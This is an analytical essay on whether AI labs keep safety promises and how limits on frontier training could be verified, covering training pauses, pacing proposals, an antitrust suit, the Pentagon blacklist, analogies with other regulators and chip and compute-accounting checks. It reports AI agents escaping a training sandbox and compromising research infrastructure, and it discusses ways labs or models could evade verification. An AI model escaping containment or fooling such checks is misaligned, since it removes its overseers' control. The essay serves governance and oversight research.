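Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports outside experts' estimate that investigating the escape used $4 million to $15 million worth of computing. The new monitoring is a more lasting expense, adding about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. With the same budget, OpenAI can do only five-sixths as much of that work (1 ÷ 1.2) as a rival that doesn't monitor.

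Anthropic said in August that it didn't need to slow down. By 2 September it had become the second of the leading labs to reveal a temporary pause in some of its advanced training (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). Later that month an OpenAI agent escaped from a training sandbox, and OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models and also paused testing them. OpenAI says the pause came "at a real competitive cost" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

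These pauses are the best evidence against the view that competition always overrides safety promises. OpenAI gave up training time on its most valuable models during a close race, and did so again a few weeks later. But it also had practical reasons to pause. A lab whose agents keep escaping may face lawsuits and regulators, and OpenAI's agents had already compromised some of its research infrastructure. The company would have been under much less pressure to stop if its models had been able to escape but hadn't done so. Staff had also resigned, and former researchers had issued widely shared warnings, as Siddiqui (2026) describes in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. In September, OpenAI was so short of computing power that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan. Pausing a training run might have freed some chips for customers,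 though OpenAI hasn't said that it did.

OpenAI complains that cautious companies fall behind when their rivals don't follow the same standards. But OpenAI and its rivals can't see each other's training runs, so they can't check whether the others follow those standards. The public knows about these training pauses because the companies announced them, and nobody outside the companies has shown how much training stopped.

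### Two plans on one day

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had by then asked the whole industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) argued that capabilities were improving too fast for work on the risks to keep up. As Vonk (2026) points out in *Anthropic wants to slow AI down*, only the first of his plan's three steps was a commitment. Anthropic would give outside evaluators a desk, a badge and a laptop inside the company, while the other two steps were requests to everyone else.

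Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but objected to letting the industry police itself. He noted that Anthropic was then ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares to the public. A leader has an interest in a slowdown that preserves its lead, so a rival would want more than Anthropic's word before agreeing to one, even if the proposal is sound.

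On 30 November Amodei published a second essay, and a few hours later Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, published their own plan. The two companies agree that AI is becoming too powerful to let competition set the pace of development. They differ mainly over who would enforce a limit.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes principles for legislation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists five:

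1. Developers would have to assess the risks of their models.
2. They would have to submit to testing and auditing.
3. Outside evaluators would work inside the labs, with access like an employee's.
4. A speed limit would prevent full recursive self-improvement.
5. The industry would pace the development of the most advanced models.

Because these would be laws, a government could punish a lab for breaking them. The evaluators could notice a forbidden project without waiting for a model to escape. Amodei also disclosed that Anthropic was delaying its own training, as Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. The delay will last at least six weeks and covers pretraining, the first and largest stage of building its next models, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*.

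In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman propose limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve, and a lab would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what a model does. They suggest measuring progress by how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests.

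Altman and Brockman write that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than give up human control over the future, and that every leading lab should commit to the same. But they don't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a lab that broke it. They also don't mention a role for government in enforcing it. They had been more open to one in September, when OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for national and international standards, common measurements and shared rules for reporting incidents, with the United States in the lead.

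Without an enforcer, the OpenAI plan works only if each lab keeps to it voluntarily or the labs watch one another. Even agreeing on a plan has been difficult. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* reports that Altman took staff through three proposals the industry had discussed, and predicts that OpenAI will find it hard to get every leading developer to accept one.

### Collusion by another name

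AI companies that agree among themselves to slow down might be breaking the law. On 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, seeking to represent subscribers across the country. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) explains the plaintiffs' theory that a joint slowdown gives customers less for their money than competition would.

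The plaintiffs say most of the coordination took place on 12 September, when Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind each publicly responded favourably to Amodei's first essay. They also point to a July statement in which senior employees of several labs acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development and asked the government to support a global effort. The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down on its own, or to the companies asking Congress for regulation.

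Proving an agreement may be difficult. American courts generally require more than evidence that rivals behaved alike, and praising a competitor's essay falls short of promising to train fewer models. But if the plaintiffs do prove an agreement, the companies can't rely on good intentions as a defense. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down a professional society's rule that forbade engineers to compete on price. The society argued that cheap engineering would be dangerous, but the Court refused to accept competition itself as the danger.

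The suit also makes verification harder. Labs could catch one another cheating more easily if they exchanged details of their training runs, but competition authorities distrust such exchanges because sharing information helps cartels catch members who cut prices. A lab's lawyers might therefore advise against sharing the details that would make its promise credible.

Amodei had anticipated this and asked the government for a narrow waiver for some safety conversations. Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for one. Republican Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption, because the companies could use it to stifle competition. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse and propose another way to structure safety talks until the government acts. A law that limited every lab would avoid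 the problem, because the companies would be obeying the government rather than coordinating with one another, but President Trump has rejected calls for regulation.

### Google's pledge on weapons

If visibility is what matters, promises about uses should be easier to keep than promises about capabilities. In 2018, Google promised not to pursue certain AI applications, including weapons and surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. The promise followed protests by thousands of employees against the company's work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage.

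Google deleted the list in February 2025. In a post explaining its new principles, Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, wrote that countries were competing globally for AI leadership and that democracies should lead. They wanted companies and governments that share democratic values to work together on AI that supports national security. Google still says it will follow international law and human rights principles, but a company can build many weapons within those limits.

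Google withdrew its promise publicly and cited competition, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause. That competition was between countries as much as between companies, and the customers Google had been turning away were governments.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the US Defense Department in July 2025, according to SentiSense's *Pentagon Upholds Blacklisting of AI Firm Anthropic*. In later negotiations over the terms, the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. These exceptions left the military free to use Claude for most intelligence work and planning.

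The Pentagon argued that the restrictions were unnecessary because laws and military policies already covered them, as Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic’s request for relief from defence department’s advance* reports. OpenAI and xAI accepted the Pentagon's terms. In early March 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label it normally applies to companies from adversary countries such as China. Defence contractors could no longer use Claude in military work, and Anthropic couldn't win new Pentagon contracts.

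Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had issued designations under two statutes. In March, a judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked one designation, rejecting the "Orwellian notion" behind it (SiliconANGLE, *Appeals court rejects Anthropic’s bid to block Pentagon blacklisting*, 2026). In April, an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the other, although it thought Anthropic would probably "suffer some irreparable harm" (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*, 2026).

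Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that two of the three appeals judges at a hearing in May questioned whether a court could second-guess the defence secretary at all. Anthropic won a further ruling against the blacklist in late August, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). The government was expected to appeal, and the case in Washington was still open. Anthropic has kept its two restrictions so far, but no court has required the Pentagon to do business with it on those terms.

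### What a supplier can see

If the Pentagon had accepted the restrictions, Anthropic might have struggled to tell whether it was obeying them. A company that runs a model on its own servers can keep records of what ordinary customers ask and search them for abuse. But classified work happens on separate networks, where most of the supplier's staff lack clearance to read anything. The military also often gets the model through a contractor. In February 2026 The Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that the US military had used Claude through the contractor Palantir in the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro.

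A supplier can keep some control by running the model on its own cloud and sending employees with security clearances to work alongside the customer. OpenAI said its agreement with the Pentagon included both. Those employees could notice an obvious breach of the agreement, but secrecy laws would limit whom they could tell.

Even complete records might not reveal a breach. An agency could split the surveillance of a whole population into thousands of ordinary requests to translate a message, summarise a file or match two names, and each would look like legitimate intelligence work. If the model were used with weapons, its records might not show whether a person had chosen the target.

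A supplier could also train its model to refuse forbidden tasks, which would turn a use ban into a behaviour limit. But the model, like the supplier's staff, would have difficulty recognising those tasks, because it receives one request at a time and the customer can leave out the context.

The contract negotiation was the part of this dispute that outsiders could see. If Anthropic had agreed to "all lawful purposes", its staff and customers would have found out quickly, as they did with OpenAI and xAI. So the company kept a highly visible promise, about which terms it would sign. This case can't show whether a classified customer would have kept to those terms.

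### Why some promises lasted longer

| Promise | Could outsiders notice a breach? | Main cost of keeping it | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: pause if safeguards aren't ready | Hardly, since the company ran the tests | Possibly its place in the race | Withdrawn in February 2026 |
| Anthropic: stronger safeguards for models that might help make biological weapons | Partly, because users run into the filters | Reasonable, by the company's own account | In force since May 2025 |
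| OpenAI: publish risk assessments | Yes, a document is missing | Staff time, and perhaps awkward findings | Broken, according to the Midas Project |
| Google: no AI for weapons or abusive surveillance | Partly, through contracts and staff | Government business | Withdrawn in February 2025 |
| Anthropic: no mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons | Yes for the contract, hardly for classified use | A $200 million contract, then the blacklist | Kept so far |

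Visibility doesn't explain these outcomes very well. Google's pledge was easier to check than Anthropic's promise to pause, but both companies gave up their promises in the same way. Becker's theory is about people who break a rule that stays in force, whereas a company that wrote its own rule can repeal it instead of breaking it. Everyone notices the repeal, but the only penalty is criticism, which deterred neither company. Any secret breaches would be missing from the table.

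The size of the gain from breaking a promise explains the record better, at least for capabilities. Anthropic kept its promise while the safeguards were manageable and withdrew it before they threatened its competitive position. The training pauses also fit this explanation, because they lasted weeks and the companies could resume afterwards. By Karpf's account, Anthropic was ahead when it delayed for six weeks, and a short delay harms a leader less than a follower. No company has yet permanently given up a capability that its rivals were free to develop.

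The Pentagon dispute fits less neatly. The contract was small compared with the market of more than $30 trillion that Anthropic was describing to investors by August, but the blacklist was a much greater threat, and the company still didn't give in. In late February it had argued that pausing alone was pointless because others would carry on, but it didn't apply that reasoning to the Pentagon. Within about two weeks it was suffering for a refusal that was already partly pointless, since the military could use OpenAI's and xAI's models instead.

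A company's pause protects the public only if its rivals pause too, whereas a company that refuses to take part in mass surveillance at least keeps its own product out of it. Employees and customers may care about that even if the surveillance goes ahead. This kind of norm can hold without much monitoring for violations, and it seems to have been stronger at Anthropic than at its competitors.

Who the customer was probably mattered most for promises about uses. A business that dislikes a supplier's terms usually buys from somebody else. The US government could also tell its contractors to stop using Claude in military work, which made keeping the promise far more expensive than losing one sale. The same government would have to enforce any American ban on these uses.

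## How do regulators police hidden activity in other industries?

The strongest objection to the idea that visibility decides which AI red lines hold is that governments have long enforced rules on conduct the public can't see. People outside a nuclear plant can't see its pipes corrode, and depositors can't read their bank's loan files. If regulators can police these things, they could presumably police AI labs too, and the failures described so far would have more to do with weak laws than with secrecy.

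### An office inside the plant

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has stationed its own staff at nuclear plants since 1978. Each plant has at least two of these resident inspectors, according to the NRC. They read the control room's logbooks, watch repairs and tests, and check whether the operator has fixed known problems. Workers can also bring them safety concerns.

A federal rule, reproduced by FindLaw, requires nuclear plants to give inspectors a rent-free office where nobody can see or overhear them. Inspectors get "immediate unfettered access", on the same terms as regular employees, and plant staff may not warn one another that an inspector has arrived. One critic objected that this amounted to a search without a warrant. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) replied that licence holders have consented to inspection in advance, and that the law requires federal employees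 to keep a company's proprietary information confidential.

The plants pay for nearly all of this. *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (King, 2026) puts routine inspection at 2,012 hours a year for a typical two-reactor site. The NRC's *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026) sets an hourly rate of $337, so those hours would cost about $680,000. Each reactor also owes an annual fee of $5.55 million, which helps fund the NRC's other work on reactors, such as research.

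The worst problem inspectors are known to have missed was at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In March 2002 the operator found that leaking acid had eaten a pineapple-sized hole in the six-inch-thick steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a steel lining less than a third of an inch thick to hold back the cooling water. The corrosion had probably been going on for several years.

GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by Congress's auditors, found that the resident inspectors had seen acid deposits on the lid and air monitors clogged with acid. They didn't realise what these signs meant, so they didn't fully report them to colleagues who might have. The NRC also rated the operator a "good performer", which meant fewer inspections. According to an NRC report from the time, Congress had worried early on that a resident inspector might lack the technical breadth to oversee a whole plant.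 The operator later admitted that its employees had given the NRC false information and paid $28 million.

In March 2026 the NRC (2026) approved a 38% cut in routine inspection hours, though each plant will keep its two resident inspectors. The cut has a reasonable basis, since King reports that the number of events that could have led to a serious accident has fallen by about 60% in 25 years. But good inspections help produce such a record, which is then used to justify fewer inspections. King even proposed spending less inspection time on boric acid corrosion, which damaged Davis-Besse.

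### Confidential books

Bank examiners have even broader legal powers. The law, set out in the Federal Reserve's *Section 21. Bank Examinations*, lets them examine "all the affairs" of a national bank and question its staff under oath. They may also examine its sister companies, so a bank can't hide a risky business in one. If a sister company refuses, the bank can lose its charter, or licence to operate.

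Federal agencies must conduct a full on-site examination of each bank at least once every 12 months, or every 18 months for some small banks, according to PolicyRisk. The largest banks have examiners working in their offices all year. Examiners see which customers are struggling to repay and what the bank plans to do next. They can go to prison for disclosing borrowers' names without permission, so banks can share this information with the government without revealing it to competitors.

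The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks and spent about $1.3 billion in fiscal year 2025. The OCC's *Congressional Budget Justification and Annual Performance Plan and Report* shows that roughly 94% of its funding comes from charges on the banks it oversees. Its costs came to $7.14 for every $100,000 of bank assets, or about $714,000 for a bank with $10 billion in assets.

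Silicon Valley Bank, which the Federal Reserve supervised, failed in March 2023. It had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. Supervisors knew the bank was in poor shape. In a review after the failure, the Federal Reserve (2023) counted 31 warnings that the bank had not dealt with, three times the average for similar banks. Supervisors had underestimated the danger and were too slow to make the bank fix the problems they did see.

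Officials still disagree about why supervisors did not act more forcefully at Silicon Valley Bank (SVB). The 2023 review partly blamed looser rules and pressure on supervisors to be less assertive. A new outside review, whose first findings came out in September 2026, instead blames a "culture of risk aversion" among supervisors and a lack of clarity about who made decisions, according to Law360's *Fed 'Risk Aversion' Contributed To SVB's Failure, Report Says*. *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later* (Campbell, 2026) points out that the new review has so far mainly reassessed three earlier government reviews. Neither the 2023 review nor the new one suggests that the examiners needed more access. In Becker's terms, the bank's problems were likely to be noticed but unlikely to be punished.

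Bank supervision is also shrinking. The OCC expects its supervision staff to fall from 3,090 to 2,455 in a year. The Federal Reserve's supervision division planned to cut its posts from nearly 500 to about 350 by the end of 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Fed’s Bowman Moves to Reduce Bank-Supervision Unit By About 30%* (2025). Several senators have also asked about reports that the official in charge removed or pressured examiners after bank executives complained about them, as described in the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren, Gallego, Colleagues Push Fed Vice Chair Bowman on Troubling Leadership*. Even if those reports are wrong, examiners who have heard them may hesitate to upset a bank.

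### Laboratories that hold dangerous germs

An American laboratory that wants to keep anthrax, Ebola or any of several dozen other germs and toxins must register with the federal government. A 2002 law, passed after somebody mailed anthrax spores to politicians and journalists, makes it a crime to keep them without registering. The FBI checks everyone who will have access. Registration lasts up to three years, and inspectors visit before the government grants or renews it. They may also arrive without notice and copy any records. Registration is free, so taxpayers fund the inspections, but laboratories pay for the locks, guards and training the rules require.

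A registered laboratory caused the programme's most embarrassing failure. Dugway Proving Ground, an Army site in Utah, irradiated anthrax spores to kill them and sent them to researchers as harmless samples. In May 2015 a company in Maryland found that spores from one of its samples could still grow. Dugway had sent live anthrax to almost 200 laboratories around the world over 12 years. Nobody is known to have fallen ill.

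Dugway tested samples from its batches before shipping them and found nothing alive. Nobody had set a standard for how much radiation or testing was enough, so inspectors had no rule to hold Dugway to. The negative results proved little, and the same is true when tests of an AI model don't find an ability.

Registration also does little to reveal laboratories that never register. No inspection programme had found the unlicensed laboratory in Reedley, California, before a code enforcement officer noticed a garden hose running through a hole in the wall of a supposedly empty warehouse in December 2022. Inside were hundreds of mice and containers labelled with the names of dangerous viruses. Federal officials found no evidence of germs on the controlled list, though they didn't test the samples.

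### Cars that recognised a test

Volkswagen hid forbidden behaviour in the software of its diesel cars. American regulators measured exhaust by running cars on rollers in a laboratory, following a published schedule of speeds. Volkswagen's software detected the test from clues such as speed and steering wheel position. The car ran its pollution controls fully during a test but mostly turned them down on the road, which made the cars cheaper to build and more pleasant to drive.

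The first of these cars went on sale in the United States in 2008. In 2013 the International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, hired engineers at West Virginia University to measure exhaust on real roads. The group expected to show Europeans that diesel cars could be clean. The engineers put portable instruments in three cars and drove them around California, and one as far as Seattle. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, which harm people's lungs, and a Volkswagen Passat emitted 5 to 20 times. Both had passed in the laboratory. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit on the road too, so overly harsh road tests couldn't explain the Volkswagens' results.

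The project cost less than $100,000. Volkswagen blamed the results on technical faults and recalled cars for a software update that fixed little. California's regulators kept testing the cars. They and the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) refused to approve the 2016 models without an explanation. In August 2015 a Volkswagen employee told California officials about the cheating software, against his superiors' instructions. The company formally admitted to it in September, about seven years after it began selling the cars.

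About 11 million cars worldwide had the software, nearly 600,000 of them in the United States. Volkswagen pleaded guilty to American criminal charges, paid $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties, and agreed to spend up to $14.7 billion on buying back cars and making amends. Two employees went to prison in the United States, and the scandal eventually cost the company more than €30 billion. Such penalties should have deterred almost anyone, but Volkswagen had little reason to expect them after years of passing tests.

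Volkswagen hid its breach of emissions rules, but its cars were on sale to the public. Anyone could rent one, and the engineers who measured the exhaust didn't need the company's permission. Outsiders can't test an AI model this way if a lab keeps it for its own research.

### What these regimes have in common

Five conditions helped regulators in these industries, though not every industry had all of them.

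| Condition | Example from another industry | AI labs today |
|---|---|---|
| A licence that the regulator can withdraw | The EPA wouldn't approve Volkswagen's 2016 models | No licence for training or internal use; the EU can take a released model off the market |
| A measurable standard | Grams of nitrogen oxides per mile | Training compute is measurable; dangerous capabilities mostly aren't |
| A right of entry | Nuclear inspectors come and go like employees | The EU can demand documents and access to models; California can't demand access under SB 53 |
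| Protected whistleblowers | Federal law protects nuclear workers who report safety problems | California protects some safety staff; the EU has a confidential channel |
| One government with authority over the firm | Federal regulators can close a bank | Each lab answers to its home government, but no government has authority over all of them |

A legislature could create most of what is missing by requiring a licence for the largest training runs and making inspection a condition of holding it, as the NRC does for reactors. That would also settle whether the law covers research, because a lab would need the licence before it had a product. The cost needn't be a serious obstacle. A fee the size of a reactor's would be about 1.1% of annual revenue for a company that only just met California's $500 million threshold, and far less for the leading labs.

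Finding inspectors would probably be harder than paying for them. The NRC has about 150 resident inspectors, roughly four times the staff that the EU's unit for evaluating AI models had in August, and they oversee an industry whose technology changes slowly. Davis-Besse shows what can happen when inspectors don't recognise what they see. People who would recognise a dangerous training project can usually earn much more at a lab, and a regulator that hires them from labs has to worry about their loyalties.

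The law can't set a measurable standard until researchers know how to measure what it forbids. Bank supervision suggests that regulators can sometimes manage without one. Examiners judge whether a bank is run in a "safe and sound" manner, which no instrument can measure, and the bank usually cooperates because it depends on its charter. A regulator with the power to license AI labs could use its judgement similarly. But Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors hesitated to act even though they had found many problems. Officials with weaker evidence about an AI model would probably hesitate more, especially if the company was about to release its most profitable product.

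Regulators could also set standards for precautions instead of capabilities, as Harshvardhan Pandit suggested for AI labs. Much of a resident inspector's work is checking precautions, such as whether the plant tested a pump on time or fixed a fault it had recorded. Rules like these would make an AI model less likely to escape, but the lab could still build it.

The objection is partly right, because a government that can enter a company's premises can enforce rules against secret activity there. But nuclear and banking regulators mostly control how companies run a permitted business, and even they miss serious problems for years. A capability limit would have to forbid something that AI companies badly want and inspectors can't yet measure.

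### Where no government is in charge

Rival states can't copy the last condition, because nobody can withdraw a country's licence to develop AI the way the NRC can shut down a reactor or the OCC can take away a bank's charter. As with nuclear safeguards, international inspectors can enter only with the host state's consent, which it can later revoke. Confidentiality is also harder to promise to a state than to a bank, because a foreign inspector may pass secrets to an intelligence agency.

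Control over access to a market can substitute for some of this authority. Volkswagen is a German company, but it had to satisfy American regulators to sell cars in the United States. European authorities had approved millions of cars with the same software without exposing it. A government may be less eager to catch a company that employs its voters, but foreign regulators can make up for that if the company wants to sell in their countries. They would have little power over a foreign lab that used a model only for its own research or supplied it only to its own country's army, just as European regulators had little power over Clearview.

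Rivalry between states also weakens regulation at home. A reactor in Ohio can't lose its customers to a reactor in China, so the NRC can make American plants pay for inspectors without putting them at a disadvantage. AI companies compete across borders, and their governments see a lead in AI as a source of military power. A government that inspects its own labs can require all of them to stop, which removes the competitive pressure between them. It still has to decide whether to stop them while a foreign lab, which it can't inspect, continues.

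## What would it take to check a limit inside an AI lab?

An inspector with the right to enter a lab still needs something to measure. Nuclear inspectors weigh uranium, but no instrument shows whether a model could help somebody make a pathogen. People who design checks for AI therefore look for countable things that tend to go with dangerous abilities, such as the number of calculations used to train a model, the number of chips that performed them, or the model's skill at predicting text. These are proxies, and a lab under competitive pressure has a reason to look for ways to make its models more capable while staying within the limits set on them.

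### Counting calculations

Legislators have mostly chosen training compute as their proxy. The EU presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations, while California and New York start at 10²⁶. Suppose one chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a training run achieves 40% of that in practice (its *utilisation*). The run then takes

days = operations ÷ (chips × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 86,400),

where 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day.

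| Chips | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁷ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 58 days | 579 days | 16 years |
| 10,000 | 29 days | 289 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 289 days |

A training run that used 10,000 chips for most of a year would be hard to hide. But a company with 100,000 chips would finish the same run in 29 days, so an inspector who came once a year could miss all of it.

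Compute becomes a weaker proxy for capability as algorithms improve, because developers can reach the same capability with less of it, as Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, points out. Suppose the compute needed for a given ability falls to a third each year. If a model takes 10²⁶ operations to train today, an equally capable one would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ two years from now, which 10,000 chips could do in 32 days. To keep forbidding the same ability, a regulator would have to keep lowering the threshold, and each cut would cover more companies.

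Some of the strongest models may already be below the American thresholds. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in December that people tend to overestimate how much compute the company uses. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations each, and often far fewer, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). California's law also counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning after the main run, so a model's total could still cross the threshold.

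Outsiders would struggle to find out how much computation a lab used to train a model. *Over eight months of progress in two*, a forum post about Anthropic's Mythos model, guesses that training took about 10²⁷ operations but finds no reliable data. That guess may be right, since McCandlish spoke only of most models. But if it is ten times too high, Mythos is right at the legal threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

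A developer can also spread a training run over many sites. Twenty data centres with 5,000 chips each have as many chips as one cluster of 100,000. Even if slow connections between them halved their efficiency, they would finish a run of 10²⁶ operations in 58 days. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that a treaty banning large runs would encourage this, so inspectors might have to monitor fairly small data centres too.

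Reinforcement learning causes a different problem, because it can make a model far more capable without a larger pretraining run. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best models' scores began rising 90% faster in April 2024, around the time labs turned to reinforcement learning and to models that reason at length before answering. A rule can count this later training too, but much of it consists of the model generating answers, so the chips' activity looks rather like what happens when they serve customers.

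### Following the chips

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examines how states could check whether a rival determined to cheat is following rules on AI. Inspectors have to confirm that a data centre's chips did the work it declared and that this work followed the rules. They also have to rule out undeclared work, whether in the spare hours of a known data centre or on chips hidden elsewhere.

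Scher and Thiergart would track advanced chips rather than search for secret data centres, because few companies can make those chips. Inspectors could start immediately if governments let them in. They would count the chips at each site and install cameras to make sure none leave.

Future chips could report their own location. Servers at known places would send a chip a message and time its reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds is at most 300 km from the server. The chip would sign its reply with a secret key to identify itself, but a state that extracted the key could make a chip in a hidden bunker appear to be in a declared data centre.

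Once inspectors know where the chips are, they can ask what the chips were used for. In *compute accounting*, a data centre's operator keeps a register of its work and shows that the unexplained time is too short for a forbidden run. With the chip in the example, a run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 69 million chip-hours. A data centre with 100,000 chips has 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If the operator accounts for 90% of them, the remaining 7.2 million are far too few for the run. Ten such months would leave 72 million unexplained chip-hours, which is enough, so inspectors would have to add up the gaps over time and across sites.

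To test the register, inspectors could re-run random pieces of the declared work and compare the results. If a lab had falsified 5% of the pieces, re-running 50 would expose at least one falsified piece 92% of the time (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). However, the re-runs would have to take place in a data centre that both countries trusted with the lab's code and data, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". A lab might also write code that passes the re-run while hiding its purpose. Baker and colleagues list testing for such code as a problem researchers still have to solve.

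It may be easier to limit how much data passes between groups of chips. Chips that train a model together exchange enormous amounts of data, while a model that answers users sends out little more than text. Inspectors could divide the chips into groups of, say, 128 and allow each group only enough outside bandwidth for text. Scher and Thiergart think this needs only minor changes to existing technology and no access to the lab's code. The limit would suit data centres that serve customers, but a site that trains permitted models would need another check.

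Even a perfect record of the calculations wouldn't show what a model can do. To measure that, a lab could run agreed tests in a *trusted execution environment*, a protected part of a chip that runs only code both sides have approved. The inspector would learn the score without seeing the weights, but would also need proof that the lab hadn't substituted a weaker model for the one it really uses. A low score would still be weak evidence that the model lacks a capability, because secure hardware doesn't make the tests better at bringing out what the model can do.

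| Method | What it could show | Is it ready? | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting chips on site | Where declared chips are | Yes, if the host agrees | Chips that nobody declared |
| Chips that report their location | Roughly where a chip is, without a visit | Needs more secure chips | Somebody extracts the secret key |
| Security features that log a chip's work | What the chip computed | Unsolved technical problems | An untrustworthy supplier |
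| Devices that tap the data passing between chips | Whether the traffic fits the declared work | One version possible in under two years, by Scher and Thiergart's estimate | Tampering; the strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Power meters and similar sensors, with re-running | Whether the declared work is real and adds up | Unsolved technical problems | Code written to fool the re-run |
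| Tests in a trusted execution environment | How a particular model scores | Basic versions soon; not yet safe against states | A poor test, or the wrong model |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Almost anything the staff know | Yes | A small, loyal team |
| National intelligence | Hidden sites and plans | Yes | Third parties can't check the evidence |

Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every practical difficulty they identified, and think states could eventually build six largely independent layers of verification, three based on hardware and three on people. But for now, they expect a determined state could get around the hardware layers. Scher and Thiergart likewise conclude that most of the methods they studied need years of research, although close physical access can often replace missing technology.

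These hardware methods don't depend on a lab releasing its model. A secret model leaves the same gap in the register as one the lab plans to sell, so chip records could cover internal models that public testing never reaches. But Baker and colleagues designed their system for work that uses thousands of chips for months. A lab could stay below that scale by giving an existing model a dangerous ability through brief further training.

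Hardware that reports on its owner also carries risks. Baker and colleagues warn that verification could expose secrets and concentrate power, especially if the mechanism that checks a chip can also shut it down. They suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown.

### What the staff know

Since the hardware isn't ready, checking a limit that took effect soon would depend on information from people. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to work well. Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how effective these methods would be, because that depends on how many people have to keep a violation secret and how loyal they are.

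Stigler's arithmetic shows that a forbidden project is more likely to be reported when more people know about it. If 500 people know and each has a 0.5% chance of reporting it, there is a 92% chance that at least one will. If only 20 know, the chance is below 10%. Automation may therefore make whistleblowing a weaker check, since a lab whose AI agents do most of the coding and experiments needs fewer people for a secret project.

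Scher and Thiergart discuss training AI systems to refuse work that would violate an international agreement. They think developers could probably do this for today's systems after a few years of research, but it may be extremely difficult for much more capable ones. A lab that planned to cheat could also train the refusal away, so inspectors would have to check for that too.

Several weak checks can combine into a stronger one. If whistleblowers, interviews and spies each had an independent 20% chance of exposing a breach, the chance that at least one would expose it is 49%. That is above the 37.5% chance of detection needed for restraint to hold in the running example from the theory of cartels. But a small team of loyal researchers would be hard for all three to catch, so the chances are unlikely to be independent, and the combined chance would be lower than 49%.

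### Limiting how well a model predicts text

On 22 November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a proxy that measures the model itself. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of a text. Its *loss* measures how badly it does:

loss = average of −ln(probability the model gave to the correct next piece).

A model that always gives the correct piece a probability of 25% has a loss of 1.39, and one that always gives it 50% has a loss of 0.69, so a lower loss is better. *Perplexity* is *e* raised to the power of the loss, which is 4 for the weaker model and 2 for the stronger one. It is roughly the number of equally likely options the model is choosing between.

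Pachocki published the losses of 13 OpenAI models since GPT-3.5, measured on a sample of the company's own code that it had kept out of their training. Cotra and Denain (2026) report in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss has fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did from 2022 to 2025. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the way OpenAI measured the loss produced this acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026) doubts this explanation in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* but notes that OpenAI admitted the sample was small.

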